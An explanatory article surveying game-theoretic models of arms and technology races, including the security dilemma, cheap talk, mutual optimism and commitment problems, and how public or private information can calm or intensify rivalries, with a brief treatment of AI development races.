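# When accurate information intensifies or dampens arms and technology races

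## Races, rivals and what can be known about them

An arms race is a build-up of weapons by rivals, each responding to the other. A technology race is a contest to be first to build or deploy a new technology, where being first brings a large advantage. Political scientists, economists and, more recently, researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have studied both. Much of their work concerns information, because a racer responds to what it believes about its rival, and that belief may be wrong.

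Many diplomats hold that better information calms rivals. In 1991 the UN General Assembly voted 150 to none, with two abstentions, for *Transparency in Armaments*, a resolution stating that openness about weapons would "ease tensions" and help governments to show restraint. The idea has lasted. In December 2025, states voted 173 to three, with one abstention, for transparency and confidence-building in outer space, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

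By contrast, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that more information generally raised the risk of disaster. In its model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI, disaster was least likely when no team knew how capable any team was, including itself.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, but they do disagree about capabilities. The delegates of 1991 worried about states misreading each other's intentions, and the harm they feared most was war. Armstrong and colleagues modelled how knowledge of capabilities affects the risk of an accident. But in an earlier UN text that appears in Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, member states warned that misperceptions of capabilities, as well as of intentions, could speed up the arms race.

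### More weapons, or a new one

*Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) defines an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions. Each side in a race sets its target in response to the other. Huntington therefore did not count the United States' naval expansion in the 1880s and 1890s, because the reasons for it apparently had nothing to do with any other power.

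That makes information part of the machinery. A government cannot match a fleet it has never heard of, and Huntington accordingly called the general availability of information about armaments a "precondition for an arms race". Before the nineteenth century a state often had only a vague idea of what its rivals were building. Better communications changed that, and in Huntington's view made races likelier. The information did not have to be good. In 1914 the Germans believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. (The two governments agreed about the armies of third countries.)

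Huntington also separated races in the number of existing weapons from races in new kinds of weapon. A technology race is an extreme case of the second kind, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give reasons for treating it separately. The winner may gain so much power so suddenly that it makes little sense to think of the rivals as bargaining over how to divide what is at stake. An arms race also brings waste and perhaps war, but developing a pathogen or a powerful AI system can harm everyone before any rival attacks another. Racers have more control over this danger than over the outbreak of war, since they can usually do the research more slowly and carefully.

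Going slowly costs something, though. The safety-performance tradeoff is the choice between taking precautions and moving faster, and Emery-Xu and colleagues write it as a subtraction:

performance = capability − safety

Each racer's safety runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions), and is also the probability that the technology works without disaster if that racer wins. Suppose a state cuts its safety from 0.9 to 0.7. Its performance rises by 0.2, which improves its odds of winning, but the chance that its victory ends in disaster rises from 10 percent to 30 percent. The loser suffers the disaster too. Real precautions do not trade off against speed at such a neat rate, but the model shows why a state might be tempted to cut them. The choice can also be about timing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its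 risks.

### Capability, intention, conduct, hazard

"Knowing more about a rival" can mean several things. One example of rivals is two fireworks makers who share a wall and compete for the town's New Year order.

- *Capability* is what a rival can do or build, and how soon: how many rockets the neighbour can turn out by 31 December.
- *Intention* is what a rival wants and would do with an advantage: whether the neighbour would be content with half the order, or wants the other workshop to close.
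- *Conduct* is what a rival is doing now: whether the neighbour is at work on a Sunday, when both promised to rest.
- *Hazard* is the danger of the technology itself, whoever builds it: how easily the new powder goes off. The answer is the same on both sides of the wall.

How much a state fears a rival usually depends on the rival's intentions as well as its capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that the United States took risks in building the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, and that it would presumably have taken fewer if the rival had been Britain. Doubt about intentions also drives the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

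A rival's conduct is easy to confuse with its capabilities and its intentions. A workshop that could run on Sundays may be keeping its promise not to, and one that is keeping its promise may plan to break it once the powder arrives. Conduct can also change overnight, so knowledge of it goes out of date faster than a count of machines.

Racers can learn about a technology's hazards without spying on their rivals. During the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. The team calculated that this was improbable, though some members kept worrying until after the first test. Other hazards show up in accident records. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a study of high-containment laboratories that estimated about one accidental infection for every 100 person-years of full-time work, so even careful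 racers face some risk.

People who argue for openness sometimes treat information about capabilities as if it were information about intentions. In 1991, delegates to the UN General Assembly wrote about misperceived intentions, then set up a Register in which governments report how many battle tanks, warships, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons they have imported and exported. The Assembly only invited states to volunteer some background on their "relevant policies". A list of tanks is evidence of capability. It may also be evidence of intention if a government buys far more than defence could require, but readers of the Register have to infer that themselves.

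### Knowing, and knowing that the other side knows

A belief is accurate if it matches the world, which is a separate question from whether information is private or public. Private information is something one side knows about itself and the other side does not. Public information is something all sides know, and know that the others know.

The effect of accurate information can depend on whether it is public. If one fireworks maker secretly looks through a neighbouring maker's window and counts the rockets, only the one who looked acts on the count. If the town newspaper publishes the count, both makers may change their plans, and each will expect the other to. The neighbour already knew the number, but now has a reason to behave differently after learning that the rival knows it too.

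Baliga and Sjöström model this effect in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. Two leaders each decide whether to be aggressive, and an extremist who knows what one of them is like sends a public message. That leader learns nothing about himself from the message, but he pays attention to it because it may change what the other leader does. Their real-world example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

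Models of technology races usually compare three conditions. Under public information, every racer knows everyone's capability. Under private information, each racer knows only its own. This seems closer to most real races; the United States, for example, ran the Manhattan Project in great secrecy. In the third condition, racers do not know even their own capability, which can happen when nobody has yet built the technology. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this condition, because organisations knew their staff and budgets but did not know how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

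### Where racers settle

To predict what racers will do, theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each racer, such that no racer could do better by changing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues describe one way teams could reach such an equilibrium. One team reduces its safety precautions slightly, the others reduce theirs in response, and so on until no team would gain by reducing them further. Every team might then prefer that all had been more careful, but none would gain by being more careful alone.

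That definition assumes that each racer knows what game it is in. Often it does not, because it cannot tell whether its rival is peaceful or hostile, strong or weak. Theorists call each such possibility a "type". An equilibrium under incomplete information, or Bayesian Nash equilibrium, is a set of plans specifying what each type of each racer would do. Each type's action must be the best one on average, given how likely each type of rival is and what each plans to do. A peaceful state may therefore arm against an equally peaceful neighbour because it cannot rule out that the neighbour is hostile. New information works by changing how likely a racer thinks each type of rival is.

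### When arming invites arming, and when it deters

Whether good news about a rival leads to restraint depends on how each side's best action changes with the other's. If I arm more when you arm more, our actions are *strategic complements*. If I ease off when you are far ahead, or press on when you hold back, they are *strategic substitutes*. In economics, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer used these terms in *Multimarket Oligopoly* to work out when a firm gains from an aggressive move once its competitors have adjusted.

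Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* summarizes the standard example of complements in conflict, which comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A homeowner hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each suspects that the other may shoot first, which makes both more dangerous. For substitutes, *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) suggests the example of a disputed territory. A country takes the land with little loss if only it sends soldiers, but if both countries do, they may end up in a war that the land is not worth. Each therefore wants to send soldiers only if the other stays out.

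Their model covers both cases with one formula. Let *h* be what a state gains (or loses, if negative) by arming against an unarmed rival. Let *c* be the extra cost to it when both arm, *d* the cost of being unarmed when the rival is armed, and *p* the chance that the rival arms. The net gain from arming is then

*h* + (*d* − *c*) × *p*

When *d* is larger than *c*, being caught unarmed is the worse fate, and arming looks better the likelier the rival is to arm. When *c* is larger, it looks worse. With some made-up numbers:

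| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from arming against an unarmed rival (*h*) | −1 | 1 |
| Extra cost when both arm (*c*) | 2 | 5 |
| Cost of being unarmed against an armed rival (*d*) | 5 | 2 |
| Net gain from arming | −1 + 3*p* | 1 − 3*p* |
| If the rival arms with chance 1/2 | 0.5, so arm | −0.5, so hold back |
| If the rival arms with chance 1/4 | −0.25, so hold back | 0.25, so arm |

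If both kinds of state receive the same accurate report, that the chance of the rival arming is a quarter rather than a half, they respond differently. The state that was arming out of fear stops, while the state that was holding back out of caution sees an opportunity and starts arming.

The effect of public messages also depends on whether the leaders' actions are complements or substitutes. In the model with the extremist, Baliga and Sjöström found that a public provocation makes both leaders more aggressive under complements. Under substitutes, a provocateur can't do this, but a public peace rally makes the leader at home back down and the foreign leader bolder.

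In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2020) concluded that actions are complements when the sides lose little from conflict and gain a large advantage by moving first, and substitutes otherwise. Real conflicts may not fit neatly into either case, because the two sides may respond to aggression differently. Baliga and Sjöström cite work on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict by David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman, who found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. In such a conflict, the same disclosure could steady one side and embolden the other.

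### What "worse" means

Information can make a race worse by leading to more arms, a higher chance of war or a higher chance of an accident. Arms controllers have long had several goals, which the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* lists as reducing the likelihood of war, limiting its destruction and cutting the cost of preparing for it. The entry includes preventing military accidents under avoiding war.

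How dangerous a race seems can depend on whether the concern is war or an accident, such as a laboratory leak. Huntington thought that an arms race could be a substitute for war as well as a prelude to it, and that races in new kinds of weapon were less likely to end in war than races in numbers of weapons. But Emery-Xu and colleagues see the greatest danger of an accident in races for new technologies.

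Accurate information can also make war more likely while reducing the number of weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state watches a weaker one trying to acquire a new weapon. The strong state's estimate of how soon the weapon will be ready predicts a preventive attack better than the fact that the weaker state is working on it. An accurate report that the work is nearly done could therefore bring on a war, and if the attack succeeded, there would be fewer weapons afterwards.

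The 1930s provide a contrary example. According to Huntington, Stanley Baldwin's government seriously delayed British rearmament because it was reluctant to believe reports of the German air build-up. Had ministers accepted the truth earlier, Britain would have had more aircraft sooner, which is worse only if a race is judged solely by the size and speed of the build-up. Whether war would also have become less likely depends on whether those aircraft would have deterred Hitler. Counting German aircraft could not settle that, because it depended on his intentions.

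## Models in which doubt about a rival's intentions drives arming

Two states can end up in an arms race that neither wants. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950 and described it as a vicious circle in which nobody feels safe enough to stop acquiring power. The historian Herbert Butterfield wrote about the same problem a year later. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, credit him with the idea that no leader can see into another leader's mind.

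In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) worked out when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He started from Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers stag to rabbit, yet each will stay only if he expects the others to stay. A hunter who voices doubt about his companions gives them a reason to leave, which gives him more reason to leave first. Disarmament works the same way if every state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and considers being the only one unarmed the worst.

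Jervis thought the fear of being the only one unarmed did most to drive the security dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an aggressor to make its intentions clear, but Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would already be in grave danger by the time it was sure of an attack. Accurate information about intentions helps a state like Austria only if it comes early.

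### Forts, tanks and the advantage of attack

Jervis argued that two conditions matter most. One is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy an army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The other is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Together they give four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
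|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but all may be able to feel secure at once |
| States can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression may pay | Doubly stable |

The second condition is whether other states can infer a state's intentions from the weapons it builds. A state cannot invade with forts alone, so building only forts shows its neighbours that it is not about to attack. An aggressor would have to build other weapons first, which would give warning. In practice, offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart. Diplomats between the world wars spent much of their time trying to distinguish them, and the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked that a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once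 fortifications kept France out of Germany, the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies.

The first condition is a fact about the technology that both sides share, and both can be wrong about it. Before 1914, Europe's leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thought that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. In the 1950s, by contrast, both superpowers relied on vulnerable bombers and missiles, which favoured whoever struck first. Jervis judged that the decade would have been more dangerous if their leaders had understood this.

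### When the rival really is greedy

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two accounts of how states come to fight. In the spiral model, both states seek only security, and each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and attacks because it thinks the others are weak or irresolute. During the Cold War, people who believed the spiral model wanted the United States to reassure the Soviet Union, while those who believed the deterrence model wanted it to be tough.

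In these models, an accurate report on a rival's intentions would calm a spiral, but if the rival is an aggressor, it would confirm the state's fear and the state should arm. British leaders in the 1930s partly blamed the First World War on needless hostility, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis thought their policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders, but that it instead "helped destroy Europe". In 1940 Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, boasted that Germany had hidden its real goals from the enemy until it was well armed.

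A state may also be both frightened and aggressive. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, calls states "greedy" if they want to expand for reasons other than security, and notes that greedy states may seek security as well. Randall Schweller argues that there is no security dilemma once one state is greedy, because the others' fear is then justified. Glaser disagrees, and adds that a pure security seeker facing a greedy rival may come to see expansion as a way to protect itself. Its preferences then change from those of a stag hunt to those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by arming whatever the other does. Learning the truth about a greedy rival could therefore make a peaceful state behave like an aggressor.

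### Suspicion without bias

Jervis attributed much of the spiral to failures of empathy. Leaders know that their own weapons are for defence, assume that the rival knows it too, and conclude that a rival who objects must be planning aggression. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that only a state considering aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty.

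If such mistakes were the whole problem, better judgment would solve it. Jervis had written that states often cannot infer motives from weapons and therefore assume the worst, but Glaser pointed out that a rational state that learned nothing from a rival's weapons would keep the opinion it already had.

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) shows that a build-up carries information about the state that builds. In the model, each state is either greedy or a security seeker, and is either trusting or fearful depending on what its private intelligence suggests about the other. A trusting security seeker may hold back where a greedy state or a fearful security seeker would build.

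In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 are greedy and all 20 build arms. Half of the other 80 also build, out of fear, so 20 of the 60 states that build are greedy. A rival that sees a state build should therefore raise its estimate that the state is greedy from 20 percent to 33 percent. That reasoning is correct even if this particular state was only afraid. If the rival builds in response, its own reputation suffers in the same way.

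Even unbiased leaders would face this problem, because they would still need information that distinguishes a state arming out of fear from one arming out of greed. Restraint can sometimes provide that information. Kydd found that weak states, and states that have much to lose from racing and war, are especially likely to hold back to signal good intentions.

### How a small fear spreads

In a model like Kydd's, with only a few types of state, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that security seekers can have reason to arm even then if there is a continuous range of types.

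In their model, two states decide at the same moment whether to arm. Each has a cost of arming, *c*, which may be moral or political as well as financial, and only the state itself knows it. For an example, let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A state that arms alone gains 0.05, minus its cost. A state that is alone in not arming loses 1.2. If neither arms, both get zero. When the rival arms with probability *p*, the two choices are worth:

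arming: 0.05 × (1 − *p*) − *c*

not arming: −1.2 × *p*

So a state arms if its cost is below 0.05 + 1.15*p*.

A state with a cost below 0.05 arms no matter what it expects. Only 5 percent of possible states are like this, and the other 95 percent would rather that nobody armed. But everyone can work out that the rival arms with a probability of at least 5 percent. That is enough to make any state with a cost below 0.1075 arm too. Now everyone knows that the probability is at least 10.75 percent, so states with costs up to 0.174 arm, and the reasoning continues:

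5% → 10.75% → 17.4% → 25.0% → 33.7% → 43.8% → 55.3% → 68.6% → 83.9% → 100%

The leaders reason through all of this before anyone buys a weapon. In the only equilibrium, every state arms, including one with a cost of 0.99.

The spread depends on how bad it is to be the only one unarmed. If that loss were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the same arithmetic would have the spread stop at a third of states. It also depends on how costs are distributed. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" is that *F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of states with costs up to *c* and *d* is the loss from being alone unarmed. If nearly all states have high costs, low-cost rivals are too rare to frighten the rest, so the condition fails and the fear can die out.

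Suppose both costs become public. In 90.25 percent of pairs (0.95 × 0.95), both costs are at least 0.05, and each state can see that the other has no wish to arm alone. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual arming, because even a state with a cost of 1 would rather arm than lose 1.2. Publishing the costs makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because each state must still expect the other to show restraint. In the remaining pairs, at least one state arms regardless, and the other arms in response.

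Publishing one side's cost would work nearly as well. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the fear has to be mutual to spread. If everyone knows that state A's cost is, say, 0.5, state B knows that a 5 percent risk is not enough to make A arm, so B has no reason to arm unless it is one of the 5 percent itself. With the example's numbers, both sides can refrain from arming in about 85 percent of pairs.

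### Whether talking helps

Leaders can say how much they dislike arming, but they cannot easily prove it. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Cheap talk seems unlikely to help here, because every state wants its rival to hold back and would therefore like to sound peaceful. If they all send the same message, nobody learns anything from it.

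Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this with an equilibrium in which states fall into three groups. "Normal" states, which have high costs of arming, truthfully say that they are doves. "Very tough" states, which have low costs, also say that they are doves but plan to arm. "Fairly tough" states, whose costs are in between, say that they are hawks.

A fairly tough state will call itself a hawk because it cares most about matching its rival, and doing so removes its uncertainty about what the rival will do. When both states say hawk, each learns that the other isn't a type that always arms, and neither arms. When one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. When both say dove, normal states hold back and very tough ones arm.

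With the numbers above, one such equilibrium counts states with costs below about 0.21 as very tough and those with costs above about 0.36 as normal. Neither side arms in about 43 percent of pairs, up from none. In another 27 percent, a very tough state arms against a normal one that trusted it. The possible gains from different kinds of information compare as follows:

| What the two states know or say | Pairs in which neither arms, in the peaceful equilibrium |
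|---|---|
| Each knows only its own cost, and they do not talk | 0% |
| Each knows only its own cost, and they exchange messages | about 43% |
| One state's cost is public | about 85% |
| Both costs are public | about 90% |

Talk works better when fewer states are the kind that always arm, and Baliga and Sjöström proved that the chance of an arms race falls almost to zero as those states become very rare. Talk can also fail completely, since there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore what they hear. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler as an example of a false dove, because he signed a treaty in 1935 limiting his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's and did not intend to keep it. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

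Acharya and Ramsay are less hopeful about talk. In their model, both sides are unsure whether offence or defence has the advantage, and each government makes its own estimate, which may be very slightly wrong. A government that estimates defence to be barely ahead will arm, because its rival may well have put offence ahead and will arm if so. A government with a slightly more reassuring estimate must then worry about facing a government like that one, and the same reasoning extends to every possible estimate.

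Acharya and Ramsay proved that no government in this model cooperates, however precise the estimates are, as long as misplaced trust is worse for it than needless arming. Two governments can each be certain that both are trustworthy, and certain that the other is certain, and still arm because they are uncertain at some further level of beliefs about each other's beliefs. Making information public therefore matters more in this model than making it precise. If the true balance were public and favoured defence, the governments would be in an ordinary stag hunt, where cooperation is an equilibrium.

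Talk did not help in most of the versions of their model that Acharya and Ramsay could solve. When only one government could speak, choosing from a finite list of messages, both still armed. States in Baliga and Sjöström's model have reasons to send different messages because they differ in how much they want to match their rival, a difference that is absent from Acharya and Ramsay's model. Acharya and Ramsay think their model fits the period before the First World War, when leaders misjudged military technology, better than the period before the Second, when the problem was Germany's aims.

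### When doubt keeps the peace

In all these models, the two sides' choices are strategic complements. Jervis noted that if a clash is so damaging that both sides would rather give way than fight, the stag hunt becomes the game of Chicken. The choices are then substitutes, and doubt about a rival's intentions can restrain both sides.

In the earlier example of a disputed territory, a state's net gain from sending soldiers was 1 − 3*p*, where *p* was the chance that the rival sent them too. Suppose that 40 percent of states are hawks that always send soldiers. Any other state's net gain from sending soldiers is then at most 1 − 3(0.4) = −0.2, so it sends none. When two of these other states meet, the territory stays empty because each suspects that the other might be a hawk.

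If both states learn that neither is a hawk, mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium, because each would gain 1 by sending soldiers if it expected the other to stay at home. One may take the land while the other backs down, or both may choose at random and sometimes both send soldiers. With strategic complements, by contrast, learning that both states were peaceful made restraint possible.

Jervis gives a historical example of the same kind of overconfidence. The mid-nineteenth-century friendship between France and Britain collapsed partly because leaders in each country felt sure that the other valued the friendship too much to end it, so they thought they could safely act against the other's interests.

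### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, separate three kinds of doubt about a rival. Mistrust is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do. Misperception is an imperfect view of the rival's conduct. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen, or how much it trusts you. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, both sides could see what had happened, but most Americans thought the visit fitted the status quo, while China took it as a significant escalation.

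Mistrust alone can cause conflict in a single encounter. Let mutual peace be worth 1 to a normal state and mutual conflict 0. A state that is aggressive alone gets *g*, which is less than 1, and its victim loses *l*. Peace is then possible only if each side thinks that the chance of facing a hostile rival is no more than

(1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*)

With *g* at 0.5 and *l* at 1, the limit is one third. Suppose everyone knows state A is peaceful, but A puts the chance that B is hostile at 40 percent, above that limit. A will be aggressive out of fear, and B, foreseeing this, will be aggressive too even if it is peaceful. In the arming example, publishing one side's cost was enough because only 5 percent of rivals were dangerous to begin with, but the truth about one side is not enough when mistrust is this high.

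Acemoglu and Wolitzky then model two states that meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. Occasionally one mistakes the other's peaceful act for a hostile one. If both know when this has happened, two peaceful states eventually settle into cooperation. A state that meets hostility after acting peacefully knows that its rival misread the act, so it does not think worse of the rival and keeps trying to cooperate.

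If mistakes are private and trust is fragile enough, a single mistake at the start leads to permanent conflict between two states that both wanted peace. Suppose state A acts peacefully, but state B thinks it saw an attack and responds with hostility. A does not know about B's mistake, so it concludes that B may be hostile by nature and retaliates. From then on, both act as a hostile state would, and neither learns anything that could change its mind.

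If states remember only the latest move, conflict comes in cycles. After enough time, a hostile act is weak evidence that the other state is hostile, because it probably continues an old quarrel that nobody can trace. A peaceful state then finds it worth trying cooperation again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this to Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars from 1851 until a power-sharing agreement in 1957.

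Kydd argued that tragic spirals between security seekers should make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky agree for a single encounter, but not for states with short memories. In their model, the share of time spent in conflict does not approach zero as mistakes become rarer. With better observation, fewer conflicts start by accident, but states also find it harder to excuse an apparent attack as an accident, so each conflict lasts longer. However, states in the model care only about the current round, and a government that looked further ahead might take more risks to restore trust.

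## Models of war between rivals who disagree about their strength

Two states can be heavily armed and still not fight. War destroys lives and property, and when it ends the two sides must still divide whatever they fought over. They could have avoided those losses by agreeing on a division beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) called the fact that states fight anyway the central puzzle about war, and asked what stops rational leaders from settling.

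The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If he was right, accurate information about capabilities should prevent many wars. In some models it does, but in others a state would start a war only if it were well informed.

### What a war is worth

In Fearon's example, two rivals can either agree on how to split $100 or fight for all of it. Each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each $20. A fight is therefore worth an average of $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

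More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be the chance that state A would win a war against state B, and let *a* and *b* be the value each would lose by fighting, whoever wins. War is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so A will not accept less than *p* − *a*, and B will not let A have more than *p* + *b*. Any share for A between those limits is better for both than fighting. These shares form the bargaining range, and its width, *a* + *b*, is the total value the war would waste.

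The argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes are hard to share, such as the Spanish throne, which was the subject of the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. But Fearon thought that states can split most things if they add money or other concessions to the deal, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. Rivals could also draw lots for an indivisible prize, though the loser might then refuse to accept the result. Powell (2006) therefore treats indivisible prizes as a problem of keeping promises.

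### Two optimists

Suppose rival A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, rival B thinks it has a 0.6 chance, and each would lose 0.1 of the disputed prize's value by fighting. The two estimates add up to 1.3, so at least one is too high. Political scientists call this mutual optimism.

| | Least that A accepts | Least that B accepts | Shares for A that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trusts its own estimate | 0.6 | 0.5 | None |
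| Both learn that A's true chance is 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

Learning the truth makes peace possible in this case, because each side finds that it is weaker than it thought. Rivals can both be too optimistic and still reach a deal if their losses from war would be large enough. If each side's losses were 0.2, A would accept 0.5 and B would accept 0.4, so they could settle without learning anything.

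Fearon did not think ignorance alone could explain a war, because leaders could tell each other what they know. Wanting a good deal stops them from doing so. A weak state gains by pretending to be strong, and a strong state may hide its strength because an enemy that knew its plans could prepare for them.

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and saw no need for real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew how far its own army had improved. According to Fearon, the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan would have lost part of its advantage if it had proved them by explaining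 how it planned to win.

Two states that agree about their strength can still misjudge each other's willingness to fight. In Fearon's model, A makes a demand and B either gives in or goes to war. If B can first announce what it would fight for, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without the announcement. Talk could help in Baliga and Sjöström's model because some states cared most about matching their rival. In Fearon's model, every B wants A to demand less, so a B that would give in makes the same threats as one that would fight.

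In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia could be more convincing by mobilising its army, because a bluffing state would be afraid to do so. But such a signal works by creating a real risk of war.

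States may be able to reveal their capabilities more easily than this suggests. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) argues from historical examples that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their strength credibly without giving up much. If so, states that stay silent about their strength often do so by choice.

### Whether rational optimists would fight

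It is odd for two rational optimists to go to war, because each can see that the other is willing to fight, which suggests that the other has good reason to expect to win. Blainey did not have to explain this, because he blamed optimism on national moods with no basis in fact. Later writers attributed optimism to private information, but Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that private information cannot explain why two rational optimists would fight.

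Their example is a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody wins or loses anything. Suppose each plans to play only with a 4, 5 or 6. Then a 4 can at best tie, so both should refuse with a 4. Once they do, a 5 can at best tie, so they should refuse with a 5 too. That leaves only the 6s, which would tie with each other and lose the fee, so nobody plays.

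Fey and Ramsay proved that war is also impossible in a class of models in which both sides know that war is wasteful, war happens only if both choose it, and either can have a peaceful settlement instead. The result holds even if the two sides reason in certain faulty ways.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar objected to the last condition because no state can impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. A state that could do so would never have to make a concession. In their own model, A makes B a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

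For example, suppose a strong B wins a war with a chance of 0.75 and a weak B with a chance of 0.25, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A can guarantee peace by offering B 0.65, which leaves 0.35 for itself. Or it can offer 0.15, which only a weak B accepts. A keeps 0.85 if B is weak, but gets a war worth 0.15 if B is strong. Even if A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth 0.36 on average, slightly more than the 0.35 A gets from the safe offer, so A risks war.

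Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that this is not mutual optimism, because only B has private information and A is optimistic about its offer. In the example, A thinks its chance of winning is 0.4 and would accept a share of 0.3, while a strong B would accept 0.65. These shares add up to less than 1, so both sides would prefer some divisions to war, but A gambles anyway. Fey and Ramsay found that when either side can start a war, one side's optimism is enough to create a risk of war. War can even happen when neither side is optimistic.

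This dispute is partly about the meaning of "mutual optimism", but it also bears on how far accurate information could help prevent war. If leaders reasoned like Alice and Bob, they would correct their own optimism, and better reports on the balance of forces would prevent few wars. Fearon doubted that leaders reason this way, and he knew of no clear case in which they took a rival's refusal to back down as a sign that their own chances of winning were lower. He thought this might mean that leaders often disagree because they judge the same complex evidence differently. If so, giving both sides the same facts might not bring them to the same estimate.

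In Fey and Ramsay's models with a fixed peaceful settlement, telling only one of two optimistic rivals the full truth always leads to war. If the informed side learns that it would gain by fighting, it attacks. If it does not attack, the other side can infer that its rival received bad news, so it becomes even more confident and attacks.

### When both sides know the truth

Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer today fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. One cause is a large advantage in striking first. Suppose A has a 0.7 chance of winning if it attacks first, and B has a 0.6 chance if B attacks first. The two optimists had the same figures, so A again demands at least 0.6 and B at least 0.5, and no division satisfies both. More information would not help, because this time both figures are correct.

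Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been large enough to cause a war on their own. Europe's leaders believed in 1914 that striking first gave an advantage, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought these advantages more often narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems more dangerous.

A shift in power can also make promises worthless. Suppose A and B have a prize of 1 to divide in each of two periods. A's chance of winning a war is 0.7 in the first period but will fall to 0.3 in the second. The winner of a war in the first period gets the prize in both periods, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If there is no war, B, the rising state, proposes the terms.

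- If A fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.
- If A keeps the peace, the most that B can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period a war would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A, so B offers 0.2. The total is at most 1.2.

A therefore attacks, although both sides would do better if A received 0.7 in each period. A would then get 1.4 instead of the 1.3 it gets from war, and B would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But A knows that B will offer only 0.2 once B is strong, so the deal fails even if B sincerely wants peace and A is sure of it.

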